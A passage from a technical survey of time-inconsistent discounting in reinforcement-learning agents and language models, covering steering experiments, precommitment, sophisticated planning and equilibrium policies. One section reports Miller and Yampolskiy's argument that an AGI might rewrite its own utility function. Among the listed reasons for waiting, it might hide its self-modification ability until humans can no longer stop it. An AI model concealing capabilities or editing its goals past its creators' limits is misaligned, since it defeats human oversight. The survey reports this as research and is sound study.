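| Steering | Multiple of the immediate sum needed to recommend waiting (average) | Answers recommending the later sum |
|---|---|---|
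| Towards short-term, α = −128 | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Towards long-term, α = 128 | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The effect was greatest at long delays. For a wait of ten years, the model steered towards the short term never recommended waiting, even for 100 times the immediate sum. When steered towards the long term, it recommended waiting for less than 1.8 times the sum, a return of about 6% a year or less. The exact figures depend on the sums tested. The test offered no sums between 10 and 100 times the immediate one, so a model that switches anywhere in that range receives the same score of 31.6.

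A comparison with random directions of the same length suggests that the direction itself matters. At full strength, steering towards the short term gave an average multiple 4.6 to 14.5 times as high as steering towards the long term, depending on the layer. With random directions, the ratio was between 0.4 and 1.7. The overall pattern held when the researchers sampled the model's words with some randomness, although the multiple without steering rose from 2.67 to 3.22.

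At full strength, the added numbers were up to about two thirds of the normal size of the activations. In a separate test with short-term and long-term answers, strong steering towards the long term at layer 44 raised the share of long-term choices from 77% to 93%. But when the model sampled its words at random, the share of responses in which the researchers' program could not identify a choice also rose, from 6.6% to 12.2%.

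Steering also affected planning. Mráz and Shenk used TravelPlanner, which tests whether a model can write complete itineraries that meet a budget and other requirements. Across 180 requests, moderate steering towards the long term raised the share of common-sense checks that the itineraries passed, while steering towards the short term lowered it. The strongest long-term steering also lowered it, probably because the model's writing became less coherent. Hardly any itineraries met all the requirements under any setting. The improvement from moderate steering may have come from the more systematic style of long-term answers rather than from greater patience.

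In the smaller model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, a few layers before the one where their probe was most accurate. Steering at layer 22 with a strength (α) of 50 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would turn an even chance into a 77% chance. At a strength of 60 in either direction, the model's writing got worse. The researchers describe their evidence for steering as suggestive.

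Mráz and Shenk did not compare steering with telling the model to think long-term, which might achieve much the same thing more easily. Mazyaki and colleagues' results suggest that instructions can strongly affect at least some models.

Neither experiment tested whether steering makes a model more consistent. Steering changes how patient a model is, but a patient hyperbolic discounter can still reverse its preferences. Steering could even cause a reversal. If an operator steers a model towards the long term while it plans and turns the steering off before it acts, the model may abandon the plan, much like an exponential agent whose discount factor changes with age.

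### Tasks with several steps

An agent shows time inconsistency most clearly when it plans and works towards a delayed reward, then gives up although nothing unexpected has happened. The questionnaire experiments do not test this behaviour, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave multi-turn tasks to future work. Some of the experiments do test abilities that an agent would need for such tasks, and they show how easily a failure of planning can be mistaken for a failure of valuation.

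Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some of the 960 prompts also set a deadline. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, yet the model chose the ten-year option in about half the cases. Impatience cannot explain this, because the mistake favours the later reward. The model's choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference.

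Without a deadline, the same model kept its preference when the options swapped places, so it had a fairly stable preference between the two sums but failed to take the deadline into account. Among 29 other models, only those from leading companies, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

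More capable models made this planning error less often. However, Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave answers about preferences that were more human-like, and so less consistent with standard theory. Better planning may therefore not correct inconsistent valuation. The evidence for this is thin, because only one of their six preference questions concerned time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value intermediate steps for the outcomes they lead to. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible outcomes, and gave the probability that each start would lead to each outcome. They checked whether a model's preferences among all four could be explained by rewards for the outcomes alone. The fit improved with model size, and it remained poor when they substituted unrealistic probabilities. Larger models therefore seem to value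 a starting situation by its likely outcomes, which any planner must do. But the models only compared descriptions, and the scenarios did not vary how long the outcomes took to arrive.

Fish and colleagues tested models on three simulated business tasks: buying equipment, assigning workers and setting prices. In each task, a model made 100 decisions in a row, with feedback after each one, and had to discover by experiment which products, assignments or prices worked best. Newer models generally did better. Some early models explored too little, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues had also found in 2024 in a simpler task.

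Exploring too little can be a sign of short-sightedness. Suppose that testing a new price costs $20 in lost profit and, on average, raises profit by $1 in every later period. With 49 periods left, the test brings in $49 and is worth doing. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the same gain at only $8.95 and does not run the test. But an agent that gives full weight to future profit may also skip it, if it doesn't realise that a better price might exist. (With 15 periods left, skipping the test is simply correct.)

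Forgetting a plan can cause a similar failure. In Fish and colleagues' tasks, each period is a separate conversation, and the model has tools for keeping notes from one period to the next. If a model decides to test a price tomorrow but does not write this down, it may never run the test. It then looks like the naive agent that always means to do a task at the next step, but it has lost the plan rather than changed its ranking of the two options.

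Good notes can also hide inconsistency. A model that reads in its notes that it decided to wait for a larger reward may stick to that decision only because it is written down, even if it would take the smaller reward when asked without the notes. To separate the model's valuation from the effect of its notes, a tester could stop the agent just before the smaller reward becomes available, restate all the payoffs, and ask for a choice both with and without the earlier plan in the notes. A model that waits only when it can see the plan has inconsistent preferences but follows its own record. A model that takes the smaller reward in both cases, after choosing to wait when both rewards were distant, has reversed its preference. The tester would first need to check that the model can find the best course when told its goal, as Fish and colleagues do with their competency score.

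It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning changes language models' time preferences. Training with a low discount factor can make an agent short-sighted, and most language models go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards answers that people like. Bini and colleagues suspect that this feedback training partly explains why larger and newer models give more human-like answers about preferences. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because all twelve models had received such training, and the older and newer ones also differed in their data and design. Comparing models with and without written reasoning does not settle the question either, because one can switch the reasoning on or off without retraining the model. A better test would give a single model the same questions and multi-step tasks before and after reinforcement learning.

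## Correction by fixing the plan at the start

An inconsistent agent changes its plans because it remeasures every delay from the present. The most direct correction is to keep measuring delays from time zero. The agent then judges every later decision by its original weights, so a reward due at step 10 still has the weight d(10) when the agent reaches step 9. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, this precommitted agent will keep to its plan, because an agent that gives each time step a fixed weight is consistent, whatever the weights are.

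In exchange, the agent needs a time-dependent policy. It may have to act differently in the same state at step 0 and at step 50, so it must receive the elapsed time as an input and learn how the value of each action changes over time.

### Working backwards with the time-zero weights

Suppose the agent has reached step t. Past rewards are the same for every plan still open to it, so it only has to compare what is left of the time-zero sum:

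d(t)·r_t + d(t+1)·r_(t+1) + d(t+2)·r_(t+2) + …

Dividing by d(t) leaves the ranking of plans unchanged and gives the present reward a weight of 1:

r_t + [d(t+1)/d(t)] · (r_(t+1) + [d(t+2)/d(t+1)]·r_(t+2) + …).

The part in round brackets is the same kind of sum, starting one step later. If Q_t(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s at step t and choosing as well as possible afterwards, then

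Q_t(s, a) = R(s, a) + [d(t+1)/d(t)] · max Q_(t+1)(s′, a′).

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. If the next state depends on chance, the agent averages over the possible next states. With exponential discounting, the ratio d(t+1)/d(t) is always γ, so the formula no longer depends on t and becomes the usual one. With hyperbolic discounting and κ = 1, the ratio is 1/2 at step 0 and 10/11 at step 9.

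In the example task, acting gives a reward of −4 immediately and 9 one step later, with κ = 1 and a deadline at step 3. The value of acting at step t is −4 plus 9 times the ratio, and the value of waiting is the ratio times the best value at the next step. The agent calculates these values backwards from the deadline to step 0.

| Step | Ratio d(t+1)/d(t) | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Choice |
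|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4/5 | 3.2 | 0 | act |
| 2 | 3/4 | 2.75 | 2.4 | act |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 1.83 | act |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | wait |

The agent waits once and does the task at step 1, a plan worth 1 to it at the start. The naive agent goes wrong at step 1 by using the ratio 1/2 again instead of 2/3. Acting then seems worth only 0.5, so it waits again.

### Tasks without an end

A task that never ends has no last step to work back from. With exponential discounting, a program can instead start from arbitrary values and apply the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to the correct ones.

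Hyperbolic weights remove this guarantee because the ratio climbs towards 1. From step t, an error takes t + 1/κ further steps to halve. With κ = 1, that is one step from the beginning but 101 steps from step 100, so no single factor below 1 bounds the ratio at every step. The values may also be infinite. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a reward of 1 at every step has infinite value, whether it starts now or a step later.

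The steeper weights that Schultheis and colleagues use, 1/(1 + t/β₀)^α₀ with α₀ above 1, keep the values finite, but the value of a steady reward still grows over time. A reward of 1 per unit of time is worth (β₀ + t)/(α₀ − 1) at time t. With α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 5, this is 5 at the start and 105 at time 100. The ratio also still approaches 1.

Moghimi and colleagues prove that working backwards gives an optimal policy when the task has a known final step. For endless tasks, they suggest capping the ratio of each step's discount weight to the previous step's. With κ = 1 and a cap of 0.99, the agent discounts hyperbolically for the first 98 steps and exponentially after that. Its policy for the later period is stationary, and it can work backwards from the start of that period. The cap changes the weights but keeps them consistent, because each date still has a single weight.

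Moghimi and colleagues tried the version with a known end on a simulated saver, who could buy one goal halfway through and a more expensive one, worth twice as much, at the end. Over 30 periods, the saver bought the early goal in 44% of runs with hyperbolic discounting (κ = 0.05) and in 28% with exponential discounting (γ = 0.99). This difference shows only greater impatience, although the paper presents it as a preference reversal. Rewards arrive on only two dates, 15 periods apart, and hyperbolic discounting gives the later date 0.7 times the weight of the earlier one. An exponential agent with γ of about 0.977 would weight the two dates the same way and have the same best policy.

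Evaluating later choices from the starting point also prevents reversals caused by a risk penalty. The mean-variance agent described earlier planned to gamble if a coin landed tails, but took a safe 5 instead because it measured variance around a new mean after the toss. If it keeps measuring squared distance from 13, the mean it expected at the start, then after tails the gamble scores 6 − 0.1 × 65 = −0.5 and the safe payoff scores 5 − 0.1 × 64 = −1.4, so it gambles as planned. In longer problems, the right choice also depends on how much reward the agent has already collected, so Moghimi and colleagues add a running total of past rewards, which they call the stock, to the agent's state.

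### A neural network that solves the continuous-time equation

Schultheis and colleagues let time run continuously instead of in steps. The hazard rate α(t), which for their weights is the falling estimate α₀/(β₀ + t), then replaces the ratio of successive weights. The recursion becomes a *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*, the standard condition for optimal control in continuous time:

α(t)·V(x, t) = max [R(x, u, t) + ∂V/∂t + expected change in V per unit of time as the state moves].

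V(x, t) is the value of being in state x at time t, and the maximum is over the available actions u. The left side is what the agent loses per unit of time through discounting, and the right side is what it gains from current reward, the passage of time and movement to better states. With exponential discounting, a fixed environment and no final date, the ∂V/∂t term is zero and the hazard rate is constant.

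Few such equations have a solution that anyone can write down, so the method trains a neural network to satisfy the equation approximately. The network takes a state and a time as inputs and returns a value. At each round, the program

1. picks random states and times,
2. computes the network's values there, and how they change with state and time,
3. finds the best action at each point and the gap between the two sides of the equation, and
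4. adjusts the network to reduce the squared gaps.

The best action at any state and time is then the one that maximises the right side of the equation. The program checks the equation at scattered points, so it does not need a final date to start from. Rescaling all of time to fit between 0 and 1 lets it draw points from the distant future too.

In the investment task described earlier, the learned policy switches from spending to investing unless the account is already full. In the line task, the agent first goes to the small reward nearby and waits there, then leaves for the large one once the hazard rate has fallen far enough to make moving worthwhile. The values of the matching exponential agents never change with time.

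Schultheis and colleagues reasonably call these solutions plausible, but the two tasks are small. The method needs a known model of the environment and a finite set of actions, and they expect it to converge slowly when there are many state variables.

### One special step for quasi-hyperbolic agents

Quasi-hyperbolic weights make the problem much easier. The first ratio, d(1)/d(0), is σγ, and every later one is γ, because all delayed rewards carry the same extra factor σ. The precommitted agent therefore needs a special rule only for its first decision, and from step 1 onwards it is an ordinary exponential agent.

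Eshwar (2025) proves in *Teaching Precommitted Agents* that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, any policy, however it varies over time, has the same quasi-hyperbolic value as some policy with one rule for the first step and one stationary rule for the rest. The best policy of this kind need not make random choices.

The learning algorithm keeps two tables. The first, Z, holds ordinary exponential values, and the program learns it by Q-learning. The second, Q, holds the values for the first step. Since the first reward has full weight and the rest carry σ, the value of an action at the first step is

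r + σγ · (best later value) = (1 − σ)·r + σ·(r + γ · best later value).

The last bracket is the action's exponential value, so the program can compute Q from Z. After seeing a reward r and a next state s′, it makes two updates with a learning rate η:

Z(s, a) ← Z(s, a) + η·[r + γ · max Z(s′, b) − Z(s, a)]

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η·[(1 − σ)·r + σ·Z(s, a) − Q(s, a)].

The agent uses Q to choose its first action and Z to choose all the others. Eshwar shows that both tables converge to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and the learning rate falls slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. The guarantee assumes that the program tries every action in every state in each round, which is possible in a simulator but not for an agent that encounters states one after another.

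The test case was a shop with room for two items. An item costs 5 and sells for 9, and each unsold item costs 2 per day to keep. Demand is 0, 1 or 2 items with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With σ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the algorithm found the same policy as an exact calculation.

| Items in stock | Order on the first day | Order on later days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

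The shopkeeper skimps on the first day, when the cost of stock is immediate but some of the sales come later, and keeps the shelf full from then on. A naive shopkeeper with the same weights would follow the first-day rule every day, always meaning to fill the shelf tomorrow. By these figures, the naive shopkeeper would average a profit of 2.8 per day in the long run instead of 3.8.

### Reweighting exponential values as time passes

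A hyperbolic agent needs a different ratio at every step, so two tables are not enough. Moghimi and colleagues start from the network of Fedus and colleagues, which learns values for several exponential factors and blends them in fixed proportions. They let the proportions change. If w_i is the original weight on the factor γ_i, its weight at step t is

w_i·γ_i^t / (w_1·γ_1^t + w_2·γ_2^t + …).

The weights on low discount factors soon shrink to almost nothing, so the blend moves towards the high ones. In the corridor example, an agent that averages γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 planned to take 13 at a fork two steps away, but took 10 when it got there. If the weights change over time, at step 2 they are 0.764 for γ = 0.9 and 0.236 for γ = 0.5. The reward of 13, one step past the fork, is worth 13 × (0.764 × 0.9 + 0.236 × 0.5) = 10.5, so the agent takes it as planned.

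All the estimates must describe the same future behaviour, or the blend will overvalue some options. The training method ensures this by computing every estimate for the action with the highest blended value at the next step. Over an infinite horizon, the one-step ratio approaches the largest factor in the set, which is below 1, so the values stay finite.

A few discount factors can be enough for a good approximation. Moghimi and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with six possible targets and three attitudes to risk. Blending three factors produced the correct hyperbolic plan in one of the three cases, six factors in two, and ten factors in all three.

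They then tested the method on 50 Atari games, with ten factors, κ = 0.05 and three training runs (seeds) per game. They trained for 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, and left out several especially hard games. The reweighted agent scored higher than the version with fixed proportions in 39 games, with a mean gain of 39.89% and a median gain of 18.14%. The median is the better guide because the mean can be inflated by games where the other agent scores close to zero, which makes the percentage gain enormous.

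### Consistency or patience?

Moghimi and colleagues credit the gains to time consistency, but reweighting also makes the agent more patient as the game goes on, and patience alone might raise its score. With their settings, both agents start the game giving a reward 100 steps away about 12% of the weight of an immediate one. That weight stays at 12% for the agent with fixed proportions but rises to about 80% for the reweighted agent by step 1,000, just over a minute into the game. The scores appear to count rewards equally whenever they arrive, which favours an agent that discounts them less.

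Three further comparisons help to separate the explanations.

| Opponent of the reweighted agent | Receives the time? | Games won by the reweighted agent | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | no | 39 of 50 | 18.14% |
| Fixed proportions, with a clock | yes | 33 of 50 | 8.02% |
| One exponential factor, γ = 0.99 | no | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
| Ten factors, acting on the largest | no | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

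Giving the fixed-proportion agent a clock removed more than half of the median advantage, so much of the original gain may come from knowing the time. The remaining advantage is probably not luck, since if the two agents with clocks were equally good, one of them would win 33 or more of the 50 games in only about one in 30 such comparisons. But this comparison does not test the patience explanation, because the fixed-proportion agent is just as impatient with a clock as without one.

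The agent that acts on its largest factor is a better test of patience. That factor is close to 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away keeps more than 80% of its weight from the first step to the last. If only patience mattered, this agent should have done at least as well as the reweighted one, but it did not. However, it had no clock, and its deficit of 17.0% is about the same as the deficit of the fixed-proportion agent without a clock. A patient agent with a clock might have closed much of the gap.

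It is also possible that patience helps most when it grows during the game. A fairer baseline would be an agent with a clock and a single exponential discount factor that rises with elapsed time, chosen to match the reweighted agent's patience at each step. This agent would be about as patient but inconsistent, because it would apply a new factor to the whole future at every step. If it scored as well as the reweighted agent, patience would explain the gain. Until someone runs this comparison, the Atari results show that reweighting is useful, but not that consistency is the reason.

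### The later self's reason to defect

The recursion finds the plan that was best at the start, but it gives a later self no reason to follow that plan if that self really values rewards by their distance from the present. Such a self would prefer to wait another step in the task example, and to take the 10 at the fork in the corridor. The agent keeps to the plan only if something prevents its later self from choosing for itself. Moghimi and colleagues accept this, and describe their solution as the best plan "under the assumption of pre-commitment".

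Many programs easily satisfy that assumption. A game-playing agent that runs a time-dependent policy has no second set of weights that could revise the plan. But the plan fails if someone resets the clock. An agent that restarts its step counter every morning also makes a new plan each time, and if the restarts are frequent enough, it becomes the naive agent again. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as the start, because the weights alone do not determine it.

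The objection also doesn't apply when hyperbolic discounting comes from an unknown risk that the task will end, which is how Schultheis and colleagues interpret their weights. Such an agent updates its estimate of the risk as the task continues, and it still agrees with its original plan later. The same equation can therefore describe an agent that needs no enforcement or one that would abandon its plan without it.

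When later selves disagree, Strotz's objection to obeying an outdated plan applies, and it is fair to ask why the first self's preference should prevail. In the shop, the argument for the plan is that almost every later self also gains, because each inherits a better-stocked shelf. This argument would not support a plan that gave the first self a small pleasure but seriously harmed all the others.

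### Agents that tie their own hands

An agent may be able to limit the options its later selves can choose from. People do this with savings accounts that penalise withdrawals, and with gambling machines that make players set a spending limit in advance. *Don’t Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) reviews simulations of when a learning agent would do the same.

The agent first decides whether to keep a later choice between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later reward, or to remove that choice so that only the larger-later reward is available. Suppose the rewards are $100 immediately and $150 a day later, and the agent discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1 per day. When the choice arrives, the $150 is worth only $75 to the agent, so it would take the $100. Six days earlier, the $100 is worth $14.29 and the $150 is worth $18.75, so the agent prefers to remove the choice. With these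 values, it will do so only if the opportunity comes more than a day before the choice. An exponential agent that would take the $100 has no reason to remove the choice, however early the opportunity comes.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared four learning models that were meant to discount hyperbolically. Three did so only in special cases, such as a single step between choice and reward, and never bound themselves in advance. The fourth, their own model of many micro-agents, did bind itself. It needed no explicit knowledge that its preferences would change. It learned from experience that facing the choice led to the small reward, and from a distance it valued that reward less than the larger one.

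In the corridor example, whether the agent binds itself depends on how it was trained. If its two estimates describe what it will really do at the fork, it values a forced 13 at 5.55 and a free choice at 5.30, so it binds itself to the 13. With ordinary Q-learning, it overestimates the free choice at 5.99, so it leaves the choice open and then takes the 10.

The simulations led to several predictions about people. Binding should be more attractive when the larger reward is much larger and much later, which suggests that someone trying to quit a drug should think of their long-term health rather than the money saved. More impulsive people should respond more strongly to a longer gap between binding and temptation. The exact shape of the discount curve should matter too. Kurth-Nelson and Redish took the measured curves of two people with almost the same fitted κ and calculated that only one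 would bind themselves in the $100 and $150 example. They did not observe either person making that choice, and at the time there was no established laboratory test of self-binding in people.

To bind itself, an agent must also have an action that does so and recognise what that action does. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that pointing out the option might help people. In a program, the designer decides whether the option exists.

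### An AI that rewrites its own weights

A program able to edit its own code could also change its *utility function*, the formula for what it wants. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, by Miller and Yampolskiy, considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broad abilities like a person's, that begins with the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t). Theorists often expect an AGI to protect its utility function, because a version of itself with other goals would do less to achieve its present ones. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an inconsistent AI instead has an incentive to change the function, because its future selves are in effect other agents who disagree with it, and the change can make them agree.

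The change they propose is to use the weights

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of periods since the change. This keeps the original starting point, so every date retains the weight it had when the AI made the change. In their example, an agent on Monday looks ahead to a choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. It values them at 8 and 10 and hopes to wait. On Tuesday, the old weights give 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. The new ones, with m = 1, still give 8 and 10, so it waits.

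Rewriting the weights removes the AI's later motive to abandon the plan, whereas a lock only removes the opportunity and a penalty only makes abandoning it less rewarding. Rewriting also makes the AI more far-sighted over time, as power discounting does. Its κ, measured from whatever period it is in, falls from 1 at the start to 0.01 after 99 periods. Someone who measured the AI's impatience at the start would badly underestimate how far ahead it would later plan.

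Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AI might not make the change, at least at first:

- its creators may have prevented it from editing its utility function;
- it may dislike the change in itself, or the change may conflict with its other goals;
- it may have other ways to control its future self;
- it may want to hide its ability to modify itself until humans can no longer stop it;
- even a brief delay may cost it resources that it could never recover;
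- according to relativity, clocks that move differently run at different rates, so there may be no single measure of elapsed time to put into the formula.

The third reason includes drastic measures. The AI might reduce its future self's intelligence or cut off some of its information, so that the future self would trust the old plan more than its own judgement. They acknowledge that this is dangerous, because a weakened agent may make poor decisions. It also works badly if the first self cannot foresee the situations the later one will face.

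The argument is conceptual and rests on two assumptions that may fail. The AI must be sophisticated enough to foresee that its preferences will change, since a naive agent would see nothing to correct. It must also be able to compare plans, but the weights 1/(1 + t + m), like the original ones, add up to infinity over an endless future. An AI that expected steady utility forever would need a final date, a cap or steeper weights to identify the best plan. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who can choose an AI's utility function to choose a time-consistent one from the start, because an AI that disagrees with its future self is harder to predict.

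## Correction by planning around one's future choices

A precommitted agent keeps to its first plan only if its later selves cannot choose again. A sophisticated agent gives up any plan that its later selves would abandon, so it keeps to the plan it makes even when they can choose again.

### A game between successive selves

One way to work out what such an agent should do is to model its decisions as a game with a separate player for each time step. Each player picks only that step's action and tries to maximize the discounted return under that step's weights. In an *equilibrium policy*, which game theorists call a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, whatever has happened so far. This condition must hold even at points the agent never reaches, because earlier players avoid or seek those points according to what would happen there.

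*Time Consistent Discounting* gives a small example. At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and go on. If it goes on, it can take 3 at step 2 and stop, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1, the agent weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

| Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
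|---|---|---|
| 4, then nothing | 8 | not available |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self values the last course most, but the second self would take the 3 immediately. A naive agent therefore continues and gets the course worth 5. A sophisticated agent takes the 4, which is worth 8, and would give up to 1 unit of value for a device that committed its second self to the last course.

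The sophisticated agent's choice depends on a temptation it never faces. If the reward of 3 at step 2 were only 1, the second self would wait for the last reward, so the first self would go on. The 4 and the course worth 9 are available in both cases, and an agent with one fixed list of weights would rank them the same way in both. Lattimore and Hutter use a random mixture of the two cases to prove that equilibrium play is not ordinary maximisation under some other set of weights.

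### Solving the task backwards from a deadline

The hyperbolic agent in the task example values doing the task now at 0.5, whichever self is deciding. It values delaying the task by one step at 1. The value falls with longer delays, to 0.5 for seven steps and 0.46 for eight.

Suppose the deadline is step 20. The self at step 20 chooses between 0.5 and nothing, so it acts. The self at step 19 predicts this and waits, because acting one step later is worth 1 to it, compared with 0.5 for acting immediately. The selves at steps 18 to 14 wait for the same reason, with longer delays. At step 13, waiting seven steps is worth exactly as much as acting immediately, and we assume that a self waits when indifferent. At step 12, waiting eight steps is worth only 0.46, so that self acts.

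The self at step 11 waits because it expects the self at step 12 to act, and the pattern repeats at earlier steps. Only the selves at steps 20, 12 and 4 would act, so an agent that starts at step 0 does the task at step 4. It never delays by more than seven steps, however distant the deadline.

| Deadline | Naive agent acts at | Sophisticated agent acts at | Precommitted agent acts at |
|---|---|---|---|
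| Step 3 | step 3 (0.80) | step 3 (0.80) | step 1 (1) |
| Step 8 | step 8 (0.46) | step 0 (0.50) | step 1 (1) |
| Step 9 | step 9 (0.42) | step 1 (1) | step 1 (1) |
| Step 20 | step 20 (0.22) | step 4 (0.70) | step 1 (1) |
| Step 100 | step 100 (0.05) | step 4 (0.70) | step 1 (1) |

The figures in brackets are the values to the self at step 0. Foresight makes no difference when the deadline is close, but it prevents a long delay when the deadline is far away. Moving the deadline from step 8 to step 9 doubles the plan's value to the self at step 0, because the result depends on the remainder when the deadline is divided by eight.

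### Existence and multiple solutions

Without a deadline, there is no last self from which to reason backward, and some infinite games have no equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter proved that the game between an agent's present and future selves has an equilibrium for any lists of discount weights, under the same conditions that guarantee a best plan.

The proof sets all rewards after step T to zero, solves the resulting problem backwards, and repeats this for larger and larger T. With finitely many actions, infinitely many of these solutions must match at the first step, infinitely many of those must also match at the second, and so on. The policy built from these matching steps is an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon problem, because what happens after a distant T hardly matters to any given self.

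The two-step agent, whose one-off reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, shows why the proof has to select among the solutions. With a cut-off at step T, the last self collects and the one before it waits. The self at T − 2 collects because the reward at T lies outside its two-step window. The agent would therefore collect at every even step if T is even and at every odd step if T is odd, so the solutions alternate as T increases and never converge.

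These two patterns are the only equilibria of the endless problem. The agent collects 1/2 at step 1 in one and 2/3 at step 2 in the other. Either way, it does better than the naive agent, which collects nothing.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could pick the better equilibrium because it moves first. But the second self could use the same argument. It would rather switch to the odd pattern and have the third self collect 3/4, and the third self would then prefer to switch back. If every self picks its favourite equilibrium, the agent postpones forever, just as the naive agent does. A program therefore has to settle on one equilibrium and keep to it, which is itself a small commitment. Lattimore and Hutter call the problem of choosing an equilibrium "surprisingly understudied" and see it as another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

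The task has even more equilibria when it has no deadline. The agent may plan to act at every eighth step, starting at any step from 0 to 7, which gives the first self between 0.5 and 1. These policies all depend on the elapsed time. The only stationary equilibrium is random, because each self would leave the task to the next one if the policy always acted, and would do the task itself if the policy never acted. If every self acts with a probability of about 8.5%, waiting is worth exactly 0.5, the same as acting at once, so no self can improve on the policy. The agent then takes nearly 11 steps on average to do the task, and no self gains from the delay.

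### Why the usual improvement argument fails

*Policy iteration* is a standard way to find a good policy. The program computes the value of its current policy in every state. It then changes each state's action to the one that looks best if the agent follows the old policy afterwards, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

With exponential discounting, no round of policy improvement can make the policy worse. Changing only the present action is a gain by the present self's values. Changing the next action as well is a gain for the next self, and the present self values that gain at γ times its size, so it is still a gain. The same holds for every later change. With other discount weights, a gain for the next self can be a loss for the present one, so this argument no longer holds.

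*Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states, A and B. In A, the agent can either move to B for no reward, or take a reward of 2 and move to B with probability 0.5. B gives a reward of 17 and returns the agent to A. The agent discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8.

| Policy in state A | Value in A | Value in B | Best single change in A |
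|---|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 18.9 | 32.1 | take the 2 once, worth 19.0 |
| Always take the 2 | 16.7 | 29.6 | move on once, worth 16.9 |
| Choose by a fair coin | 18.0 | 31.0 | none |

If the agent's policy is always to move on, taking the 2 just once looks slightly better. Policy iteration therefore changes the policy to always taking the 2, which lowers the value in both states. Under that policy, moving on looks better, so the next round changes the policy back, and the program alternates between the two policies forever.

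The selves rank the agent's options in A differently. Suppose the agent moves on at every later visit. The self in A then values taking the 2 at 19.0 and moving on at 18.9. For a self one step earlier, both options lie in the future, so it weights them purely exponentially and values taking the 2 at 36.0 and moving on at 37.8. The improvement step uses only the weights of the self in A.

If policy iteration stops, its last policy is an equilibrium, because no self can gain by a single change. Lesmana, Su and Pun (2022), in *Reinventing Policy Iteration Under Time Inconsistency*, therefore judge policy iteration by whether it reaches an equilibrium rather than by whether each round improves the policy. They find both merits and shortcomings in the standard version.

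### Updating the last self first

An obvious fix is to update the selves in reverse order, starting with the last. When the program reaches step t, it has already fixed every later self's rule, so it can work out the rewards that will follow each action and weight them as the self at step t would. It picks the best action and moves to step t − 1, and updating these earlier steps never requires it to revise a choice it has already made.

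Planning around future choices takes more computation than planning with exponential discounting, where each step can reuse the values computed for the next step. Without exponential discounting, those values are correct only for the self that computed them, so each earlier self has to evaluate the whole remaining course again with its own weights. A problem with 100 steps therefore needs about 5,000 rounds of evaluation instead of 100.

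In 2021, Lesmana and Pun developed a reinforcement-learning approach of this kind for tasks with a fixed end. In a 2022 paper with Su, they proposed *backward Q-learning* for endless tasks with non-exponential discounting. The method is designed to find an equilibrium rather than the best plan for the first self. They compared it with other approximate forms of policy iteration in two grid worlds.

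*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) shows that an endless task can also have a natural place to start the backward pass when the agent's exponential discount factor changes with age. The paper assumes that the factor approaches a limit and that the agent knows the whole sequence of factors in advance. Once the factor is close enough to its limit, the best stationary policy stops changing, so all selves from some step T onwards can share it. The program computes this policy and then works back from T to the start.

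The method also requires that no two policies with different values are both optimal at the limit. Otherwise, the best policy could keep changing however close the discount factor came to the limit. This condition fails at only finitely many discount factors, because the difference between two such policies' values is a ratio of polynomials in γ with finitely many zeros.

In one of their examples, the first self has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later selves have 0.8. An agent with a constant factor of 0.1 would stay in the starting state, and one with a constant factor of 0.8 would move to a second state. The first self instead takes an immediate reward of 4 by moving to a third state, which then gives a reward of 3 at every step. It does this because, if it stayed, the next self would move to the second state and collect no reward on the way.

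The backward pass can be very long. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is *EXPTIME-hard*, meaning that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. This is true even if the discount factor stays constant until step T and is 0 afterwards. A description can use just 30 binary digits to specify a T of a billion steps, and no method can avoid work on that scale in every case. The difficulty disappears if T is fixed.

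The paper also gives an approximate version, in which no self can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Such a policy exists even when two different policies are optimal at the limit. The time needed to find it depends on how quickly the discount factor converges and, for a given T, is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The paper includes small worked examples but no experiments.

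### Learning an equilibrium under quasi-hyperbolic discounting

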